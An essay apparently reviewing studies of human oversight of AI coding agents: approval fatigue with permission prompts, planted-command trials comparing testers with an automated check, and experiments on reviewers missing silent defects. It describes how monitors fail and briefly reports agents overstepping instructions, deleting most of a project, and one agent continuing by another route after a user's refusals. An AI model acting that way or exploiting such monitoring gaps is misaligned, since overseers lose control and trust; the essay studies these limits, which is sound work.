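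Before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Sánchez treats the finding as an early signal, which seems right. The study did not assign examinations at random, so the patients who had unaided examinations after the AI arrived may have differed from those who had them before. Other changes over the six months could also have contributed. The lower detection rate may not even reflect a loss of skill, because the doctors may have been as able as ever to recognise an adenoma but have become used to waiting for a mark to appear on the screen. If so, they might recover quickly once they knew that no mark was coming, whereas a real loss of skill would take practice to repair. The study does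 not distinguish between these explanations or show how long the effect lasts.

The loss has to be weighed against what the AI adds when it is on. In a separate randomised trial with 685 patients, a system of this kind raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that always used such a system might therefore find many more adenomas overall, even if its doctors became worse at finding them without it. The lost skill would matter when the system was unavailable, and perhaps also when it was running but failed to mark a growth.

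Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports on a study indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking skills they need to adapt to unexpected situations. Those skills are probably more important for a supervisor to keep than manual skills.

### Why years of experience may not teach it

Experts in many fields can see at a glance that something is wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successful intuitions of firefighters, agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuitions. The situation must contain regular cues that indicate what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

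Much of a professional's ordinary work meets both conditions reasonably well. A fire commander, for example, sees many fires and learns within minutes whether a building behaved as expected. Catching a machine's rare errors is a different task that meets the conditions poorly, even for the same person in the same room.

Suppose an engineer reviews 200 of an agent's actions every working day, and one action in a thousand is wrong. In a year of 230 working days, the engineer sees 46,000 actions, of which 46 are wrong. If the engineer catches half of the errors and never hears about the rest, they have 23 examples to learn from that year, or roughly two of each kind if there are about a dozen kinds of error.

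The missed errors harm learning more than their number suggests, because the engineer remembers each one as a correct action and may come to regard the cue that should have raised a doubt as normal. An update to the agent can also change which errors it makes, so that some of the 23 lessons no longer apply.

Hospitals show how poor this feedback can be. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been using it routinely, and no one had recognised how poorly it performed. They saw alerts for one patient at a time, as Sánchez observes, and could not judge its performance across all patients from those.

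Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. They said that professionals often have skill at some of their tasks and none at others, but feel equally confident in both.

The very experienced radiologists probably resisted nearly half of the wrong suggestions because they read the image well enough to reach a firm opinion of their own, and noticed when the suggestion disagreed with it. They can't have learned the AI's weaknesses, since the AI did not exist. Sánchez recommends a similar habit, in which doctors form their own hypotheses before they consult the system and then investigate any disagreement. This is difficult for the supervisor of a fast agent, because forming an independent opinion means doing a good part of the task oneself, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime.

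## Repeated approval requests: usage records and experiments

Permission prompts remove the time pressure, but each one requires a new judgement, and a busy agent may produce hundreds in an hour. Confirmation fatigue, also called approval fatigue, is the loss of real scrutiny when a person has to approve many similar actions. It overlaps with people's general tendency to detect less the longer they monitor something, but a person who approves a dangerous command usually had time to read it.

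### How the habit forms

Suppose the storage engineer is spending a first day with an agent. The engineer reads the early prompts in full. The agent wants to list a folder, run a test or install a package, and each request turns out to be harmless. Saying yes is immediately rewarding because the prompt disappears and the work moves on, whereas saying no means explaining what to do instead or waiting while the agent looks for another route. The prompts also have the same box and buttons, and only one line of text differs. By the afternoon, after approving forty commands, the engineer recognises the box and presses the key before reading the line, and so approves the deletion command with the wrong path.

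People respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues propose that the first exposure leaves a mental model of the stimulus, and the brain automatically compares later stimuli with it. If they seem similar, the person responds to the model and pays less attention to what is on the screen. Habituation is a kind of learning, and up to a point what the person learns is correct, because the approval box has been harmless every time. But engineers who haven't read the path in a request can't use their expertise to judge it.

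Microsoft had this problem on a large scale with Windows Vista, which asked for approval before a program changed the system. Fathi's *User Account Control* reports that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after the first major update. Approval didn't fall even though software makers had meanwhile removed many needless prompts and the share of sessions with at least one had dropped from 50% to 33%. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

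Windows Vista users had usually started the actions they were asked to approve. One complained of having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do". That was a fair reason to click yes, but it applies less to the user of an agent, because the agent chose the command.

### Computer security warnings

Brain imaging suggests that the response to a warning weakens after very few exposures. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure, and dropped further after that. In a study cited in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

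Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned the brains of 22 young, computer-literate adults while they viewed 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots, six times each in random order. Some brain regions associated with arousal responded more strongly to the warnings, but with repetition the response in those regions faded about as much for warnings as for ordinary screenshots. Activity rose in regions that other studies have linked to inattention. Participants only pressed a key to indicate whether each image was common in their experience, so the study doesn't show that they would have made worse decisions. The weaker response by the sixth viewing could also partly reflect easier recognition.

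Vance and colleagues measured students' decisions in a three-week field experiment. Students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones, from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Each app came with a list of requested permissions. The researchers told the students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and made them pass a quiz on the four. Students who approved too many such apps risked losing course credit.

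The analysis covered 102 students, who saw about 71 warnings each. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the share of risky apps refused fell from 87% to 55%.

The students may have relaxed because nothing bad happened after they installed a risky app, and refusing one meant finding another to review. Ignorance doesn't explain the fall, because they had passed the quiz and still rated their concern about the four permissions at 6 out of 7 on average after the experiment. The rarity of forbidden permissions doesn't explain it either, because more than a third of the warnings contained one.

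A second group faced the same incentives, but its warnings changed in appearance every few days, rotating through 16 versions, half of them animated. In this group refusals fell only from 87% to 76%, so varying the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline. At least part of the decline must therefore have come from seeing the same screen repeatedly. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, also found that varied warnings kept their advantage through five days of brain scans.

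Varied warnings still became less effective, and three weeks is too short to tell whether people would eventually learn to ignore the animations as well. Varying the warnings also helps with only one of the supervisor's steps. A red background may make the engineer look at a path, but it doesn't help them judge whether it is right.

The students' 71 warnings came over three weeks, and a programmer may answer that many permission prompts in a day. People seem to pay less attention when prompts are more frequent. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people saw a dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up by the same research group, showing the dialog more often cut the proportion who noticed by about two-thirds. However, attention partly recovered after a day without warnings.

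### Approvals, plans and settings

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole task.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex. The figure alone can't establish that, because if 99 commands in 100 are fine, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. The number of rejected plans doesn't measure how many errors users caught either, because a user may reject a sound plan as a matter of taste or because seeing it written out changes what they want.

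The gap between the two figures still shows that users of the same product are willing to say no when they have a reason to. A plan concerns what the agent will do, which users mostly decide for themselves. Plans also come up less often, and someone who knows the project can object to one without having to interpret a shell command. Expertise in the field probably affects how users review plans more than how they review the hundredth command of the day.

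Many users reduce the number of prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules are very broad. Permission to run any Python program, for example, is in practice permission to run anything. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

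In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from asking for approval to "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews actions and blocks the risky ones. Other companies have made similar changes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that replaces the user's approval when OpenAI's Codex tries to act outside its restricted workspace. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the coding tool Cursor now uses a similar reviewer by default for new users, because people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks.

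### A trial with planted commands

Measuring how many dangerous commands people stop requires planting some. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

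The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). The automated check, a language model that evaluates an action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. So both blocked 137, and neither blocked 110. Having testers review the commands the check allowed would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943. Testers caught about 15% of the commands the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, so these were apparently harder for people as well.

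Testers caught about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop, but each session contained only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The app-store experiment followed the same students for three weeks, so it is better evidence that individuals get worse over time.

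The company that ran the trial was deciding whether to make the check its default, and it published the results when it announced that it would. It benefits when its agent works longer without stopping. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and a gap of 75 percentage points would still be large even if they were somewhat off, but the trial's design favoured the check in some ways.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose, and a person who approves a destructive command in a disposable workspace may be acting sensibly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant a request when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic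 gives no breakdown by programming skill, so the trial can't show whether experts would have caught more.

The most important missing number is how often the testers refused safe commands, which is needed to calculate their sensitivity. If they refused 13.6% of safe commands, the same rate as for dangerous ones, d′ was 0 and they couldn't tell the two apart. If they refused 3%, the rate in ordinary use, d′ was about 0.8. If they refused only one in a thousand, d′ was about 2 and their criterion for refusing was extremely strict. Testers with a d′ of 2 could catch far more dangerous commands by becoming more suspicious, whereas those with a d′ of 0 would only refuse more commands at random.

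Anthropic's earlier tests give a partial measure of the check's false alarms. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. That sample is small, and its cases were harder to catch than the planted commands. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not want it to overwrite the project's history.

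Users know what they meant, so an attentive user should do better than the check on these cases. Anthropic accepts this. It said the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still recommends that users review changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Anthropic also examined real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, as graded by a model, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had something at stake, but they had also chosen their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work. The comparison makes it less likely that the trial's result came purely from its artificial setting, but it shows little else.

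### What a 13.6% catch rate means

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The number of prompts a supervisor answers for each dangerous command caught is

prompts per catch = 1 ÷ (share of prompts that are dangerous × catch rate)

If 1 in 1,000 prompts is for a dangerous command and a person catches 13.6% of those, they would catch one in about every 7,350 prompts (1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136)). At 100 prompts a day, that is about one catch every 15 working weeks. If they refused 3% of all prompts, they would refuse about 220 in that period, and all but one of those would be for safe commands.

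| Who reviews | Catch rate | Prompts or actions per catch | Dangerous commands let through per catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester, early in a session | 17% | 5,900 | 4.9 |
| Tester, average | 13.6% | 7,350 | 6.4 |
| Tester, after 50 prompts | 5% | 20,000 | 19 |
| Automated check | 89% | 1,120 | 0.1 |

These figures depend on the trial's catch rates holding when danger is this rare. Research on rare targets suggests the rates would be lower.

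The prompts still have some value. At five seconds each, 7,350 prompts take about ten hours, and a company would gladly pay for ten hours of an engineer's time to avoid losing its customer records. But six other dangerous commands go through in the meantime, which is the reason not to rely on prompts.

### When overreach is common

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of error, but with a very different task. People who didn't work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

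The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Pooling everyone's answers gives a d′ of roughly 1.8. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

These people had no technical background, yet they blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers did. Their job was easier in several respects. Unwanted actions were common, the prompts described them in plain language, and there were only 18 prompts. Some of their approvals were also deliberate. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

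Yan's other two groups received fewer prompts. For one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the remaining ten to the user. These users blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw every action, even though having fewer prompts might have made them more careful with each one.

The last group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and so put off most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with 40% among people who had reviewed each action individually. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment didn't test that. Some of the group also joined after random assignment had ended.

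Eighteen actions are too few to cause much fatigue, so removing harmless prompts might still help over a working day. These results only count against the idea that people automatically read more carefully when they have less to read.

### Experienced users: less oversight or another kind

In Anthropic's usage study, experienced users approved everything automatically about twice as often as newer users, but they also interrupted the agent nearly twice as often. The higher interruption rate suggests that experienced users changed how they oversee the agent rather than giving up oversight, which is also Anthropic's interpretation.

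The records are evidence against complete neglect, because people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt. They are weaker evidence that experienced users watch more closely. Interruptions could double, roughly as they did in the study, without anyone becoming more watchful. For example, users might never interrupt while approving actions by hand, because they can refuse a prompt instead, but interrupt 25% of turns when approval is automatic. If sessions contain similar numbers of turns, users who approve automatically in 20% of sessions would then interrupt 5% of turns overall, and users who do so in 40% would interrupt 10%.

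Those assumptions are extreme, and the truth probably lies between them. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more guidance, and that part of the change may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences, since its default settings at the time steered beginners towards approving each action. The study compared users at different levels of experience, so the most experienced group also leaves out everyone who tried Claude Code and stopped using it, including people who were disappointed with it.

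The number of interventions also depends on the agent. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes.

People seem less likely to approve each step when a task is harder. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical, and experienced users may take on more of these tasks.

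A log showing that someone approved a command after two seconds doesn't show whether they read it or already knew what it would be from following the agent's work. It also leaves out any backup made beforehand or careful review done afterwards in another program. Because nobody has marked which actions were wrong, the logs show when users interrupted the agent but not which failures passed without an interruption. Experts have clearly changed how they supervise, but it is unknown whether the new way catches as many failures as careful approval would. The experiments with planted commands suggest that approval as people actually practise it is a low standard for comparison.

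### Why practitioners say yes

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. About 48% of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were probably less careful than they reported, since 70% said on another question that they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% who said they read requests carefully.

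Practitioners describe this habit in the interviews. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept resembling each other, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third had three hours to deliver some work and decided to test the result without reading anything. Deadlines and lost speed, which changing a prompt's colour would not fix, matter here as much as fading attention.

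Refusing can be frustrating, too. After one interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, it stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the original refusals. A person who suspects that the agent will just work around a refusal has less reason to study the next request.

Practitioners save some of their attention for actions they consider dangerous. In the survey, 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never grant an agent full administrator access. Half set limits before the agent starts, and 69% said they interrupt or redirect it while it works. This supports the view that experienced people change the form of their oversight. But 40% said they sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring, which one described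 as crossing their fingers.

This mixture of reasons makes past approvals a bad guide to what someone wants. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. If a tool stopped asking about deletions because the engineer kept approving them, it would make permanent the engineer's habit of approving deletions without checking them.

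In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including real losses, demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the problem was automatic approval, which people turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. One person turned off deletion protection so an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

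People report spectacular losses more readily than uneventful days, so these counts don't show how risky automatic approval is. They do suggest that confirmation fatigue causes harm in two ways. People approve requests they haven't read, and they turn off the prompts, so a dangerous command can run without anyone being asked to approve it.

In 31 of the 105 reports, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sound decision. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a Python script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and even an expert who reads the prompt carefully can't know what that code will do without opening the script.

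## Experiments on how well people check the work of AI agents

A permission prompt may leave out information a reviewer needs, but finished work usually contains it. Many organisations depend on people to check finished work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Silent defects, which set off no visible warning, are the hardest errors for a reviewer to find.

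### Silent defects in finished code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent to write six short functions each. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that two of the six solutions were correct, two contained a mistake that failed the automatic checks, and two contained a silent defect that passed them. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting a solution, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on only when they were satisfied.

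The programmers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, so programming skill seems to have helped. But people who often handed multi-step jobs to an AI agent caught no more defects than people who rarely did.

The groups were small, with 6 beginners, 23 intermediates and 7 advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. The advanced group fixed 8 of 14 defects (57.1%), two per person. At least one of them must have fixed both, and the figure would have been 43% if that person had fixed neither. Across all 36 people, chance alone would produce a trend this strong about 4% of the time.

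In one task, the agent had to write a function that calculates what each club member owes from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. Its code ignored refunds. If the club charges a member $50 and then refunds it, the balance should be zero, but the code returns $50. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal the error. The code would even pass a sensible test that includes a cancelled charge. To find the error, the programmer has to think to test a refund or read the lines that should handle one.

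Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People made two more fixes in other ways, such as reading and editing the code directly. The largest number of failures came early in the process. In 23 tasks, people made only general checks. In five, they tested a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect. In another five, they had the evidence on the screen but didn't realise what it meant.

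Skilled programmers probably did better mainly because they chose better tests, but the paper doesn't break these stages down by skill. Between the first three tasks and the last three, participants learned which of their solutions had been wrong, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One participant said the poor result made them think "there might be a trap in the questions".

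That is the closest the experiment came to teaching people how such tools fail. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and few reviewers get feedback that quickly at work.

The kind of defect mattered at least as much as the person. Nine of the 12 people given the refund error fixed it. In another task, the code merged two classes in the same room when one ended exactly as the other began, and only one person in 12 fixed that. The overall 39% is an average over six defects, so a different six could have given a very different number.

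Checking an AI's work also takes effort that skill may not reduce. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with reading code increased programmers' workload at every level of experience, because they had to manage the AI as well as understand the code. Programmers who knew the language better read more efficiently without help, but using the AI took at least as much extra attention for them as for the others.

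### Feeling careful and catching errors

In 79% of the cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking these programmers whether they were sure. Their confidence barely fell after they learned their results.

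Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether people caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent on the repair, so it overstates how much longer they looked. More time was also not enough by itself. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task with the merged classes, where almost everyone failed, and 6.1 minutes on the one with the refunds.

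Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were somewhat informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. But they gave the ratings after each task, so finding the defect may have made them believe they had been more thorough. The ratings were little help in comparing people, because those who generally rated themselves higher did not check more.

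Reviewers spent 62% of the task without typing when they caught the defect, possibly because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Software that measured reviewers' diligence by their keystrokes might therefore give the careful ones the lowest scores.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found the same misplaced confidence in 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, and also measured false alarms. The programmers reviewed short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what a correct result must look like. About half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct ones and rejected 49% of the wrong ones, and were equally confident about both.

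If a rejected wrong assertion counts as a hit and a rejected correct one as a false alarm, the whole group's sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6, which is very low. Being more suspicious would not have helped them much, because at that sensitivity they would have had to reject about 75% of the correct assertions to catch 90% of the wrong ones.

The results for individual functions suggest that programmers judged assertions by how plausible they looked. One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, and 92% of programmers accepted the correct assertion about it, but only 10% rejected the wrong one, which mishandled repeated elements. For another function, which matched brackets, 82% rejected the wrong assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one. In both cases, most people gave the same answer whether the assertion was right or wrong. These two functions had the most lopsided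 results of the 26, and few people judged each version.

Written explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy, but explanations that left out one of an assertion's conditions made people more confident than no explanation did.

Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience or knowledge of Python predicted accuracy. The difference may come from the tasks. A programmer with a working function can test it on examples, and a skilled programmer probably picks more revealing ones, whereas Kaufman and Murali's participants had to judge a statement of logic by reading it. But their sample was more than twice as large, and the benefit of skill that Dissanayake and colleagues found depends heavily on 13 people at the two ends of the scale. It is reasonable to expect skill to help with some defects, but too early to estimate how much.

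The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models. Newer models would probably write fewer wrong assertions, but that wouldn't make the remaining errors easier to spot.

Reviewers say they are especially careful with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they demanded more evidence for AI-written code than for code written by people. Forty-four percent said they would block an AI-written change if doubts remained, while 19% said they would block a human-written change in the same situation.

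Reviewers may not take the extra care they say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as the work of either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The survey and the experiment involved different people, and a label on one revision is a weaker cue than a whole project built by an agent. Still, reviewers' saying they take extra care is poor evidence that they catch more errors.

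### The effect of a visible failure

If success makes people less careful, an obvious failure might reverse that. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed someone who had once discovered that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. The discovery "snapped me out of it", the person said.

The experiment gave some support to this idea. When a task with a silent defect came right after one with a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24 defects (50%). When a task with correct code came between the two, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9.1%). These results suggest that one success may be enough to cancel the effect of seeing a failure.

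But the 9.1% comes from only six people, and a fading warning doesn't explain why it was so low. If people simply returned to normal after a correct task, they should have caught about 39% of defects, as people who hadn't yet reached the visible failure did. Easier and harder defects fell in different places in the sequence, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Overall, people caught about two in five silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later. Dissanayake and colleagues call the effect suggestive, which may still overstate the evidence.

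### Judging the work and judging the agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has interfered with an agent. The researchers gave 303 people three tasks each, from a set of nine that included choosing a job candidate, answering emails and assessing code. They had secretly tampered with every agent. They then asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

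The headline result, that 8.6% noticed, covers the 183 people who saw only a general notice at the start. It appears to be a percentage of tasks rather than people, since those 183 people did 549 tasks and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. The same calculation reproduces the paper's other group percentages. The paper also divides all 303 participants into 85 who noticed something and 218 who didn't, so more than a quarter became suspicious at least once, though far fewer could say what was wrong.

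Every agent had been tampered with, so the experiment also could not measure a false-alarm rate. Some of the people who answered "unsure" might have said the same about an agent that was working properly.

Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox". Among people who saw only the general notice, the 69 who worked in IT noticed something in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for the other 114. In the two coding tasks, the rates were 0% and 9.1% for the IT professionals and 8.1% and 13.5% for everyone else.

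These differences are too small to support the name. If about a third of each group did the coding tasks, as the percentages imply, the comparisons are between roughly 22 professionals and 37 others. In the first task, none of the professionals and three of the others noticed something. If two professionals had noticed something, the professionals would have had the higher rate. Over all the tasks, chance would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time if the groups were equally good.

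The comparison also isn't really between experts and beginners. The "experts" were people with IT jobs, even when the task was to read a medical questionnaire. The coding tasks were meant for people with relevant experience, so many of the non-professionals who did them could probably program.

Results by education add a little support to the idea that general ability doesn't help. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed problems in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Knowing that AI systems go wrong seemed more useful. People who had heard of or experienced such failures, or were unsure whether they had, noticed problems nearly twice as often as those who said they had not (9.5% against 5.0%). Participants' confidence in their ability to spot problems made no difference, and neither did how often they said they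 double-checked AI output.

A difference in tasks may explain why more skilled people did better in *Looks Fine to Me* but not in Li and colleagues' experiment. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had a list of requirements and had to decide whether the code met them. Li and colleagues' participants had a job to finish and were not told to look for an intruder. Li and colleagues suggest that professionals use their knowledge to judge what the agent produced, but trust the way it did the work.

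Both results could be true of the same engineer. Suppose the storage agent deletes the right test data but also changes who can read the customer records. The engineer's knowledge of storage helps confirm that the right files are gone, but it doesn't help catch the changed permissions unless the engineer also looks at what else the agent did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues more generally that human checks are limited by which layer of the work people can observe. It cites a study in which people gave a coding agent feedback on its visible output alone. The agent never completed a full task, because the bugs were in the code's logic and internal state.

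The division isn't exact, because in some of Li and colleagues' tasks a reviewer could have found the problem just by carefully checking the result against the source document. To test their explanation properly, researchers would have to give the same reviewers both errors in the work and misconduct by the agent, and measure skill the same way for both. For now, the two experiments don't conflict. One gives moderate evidence that programming skill helps people find faults in code, and the other gives no good evidence that working in IT helps or hinders them in noticing a compromised agent.

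### Shortcuts in everyday work

In experiments, researchers choose what participants will check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 to find out what developers choose to check. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the three researchers.

The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started, writing standing instructions, listing things it must never delete, working out a plan with it and dividing large jobs into small ones. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. Anthropic interpreted its usage records as showing that experienced users move towards active monitoring. These interviews don't fit that interpretation well, perhaps partly because the developers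 handed over small tasks that were soon finished.

When they reviewed finished work, they relied on four shortcuts:

- If the plan was good, they assumed the agent had followed it. One developer said of the steps in between, "I don't care what it does".
- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One thought that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all.
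- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line: "they looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard these as necessary adaptations to work that nobody could check in full. Developers also adjusted them to the stakes. One let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of serious software.

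*Looks Fine to Me* shows how the second shortcut fails, since every silent defect in the study passed the checks. The shortcut is riskier when an agent writes both the code and the tests. An agent that forgets to handle refunds may also forget to test them, so the tests will pass despite the omission. Similarly, one developer gives two agents the same job and feels safer when their answers match, but a match is reassuring only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

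The last shortcut matters most for the value of expertise, because agents make it easy to work outside one's own field, as the developer who released the Go feature did. Employers who rely on a supervisor's years of experience may not notice when the agent's work falls outside that experience.

Interviews record what people remember and are willing to admit, and nobody measured how many errors these developers missed. The developers also all used agents from mid-2025 on fairly short tasks.

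### Specialists checking work in their own fields

Programmers can at least run the code an agent writes, but a specialist checking a research report has to compare its claims with the literature, which can take hours for a single claim. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory to check reports by AI research agents this way.

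The conditions favoured the specialists. Each proposed questions in an area where they had published as first author, and chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. They knew the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Even so, they were right about only 60.8% of the hidden claims whose answers the researchers already knew.

Four-fifths of those claims were false, so a specialist who rejected every one would have scored about 80%. If the specialists accepted all the true claims, they must have caught about 51% of the false ones, close to the 49% that Kaufman and Murali's programmers caught. If they wrongly rejected some true claims, they caught somewhat more of the false ones. Either way, they did not reliably find errors in a fluent report about their own field.

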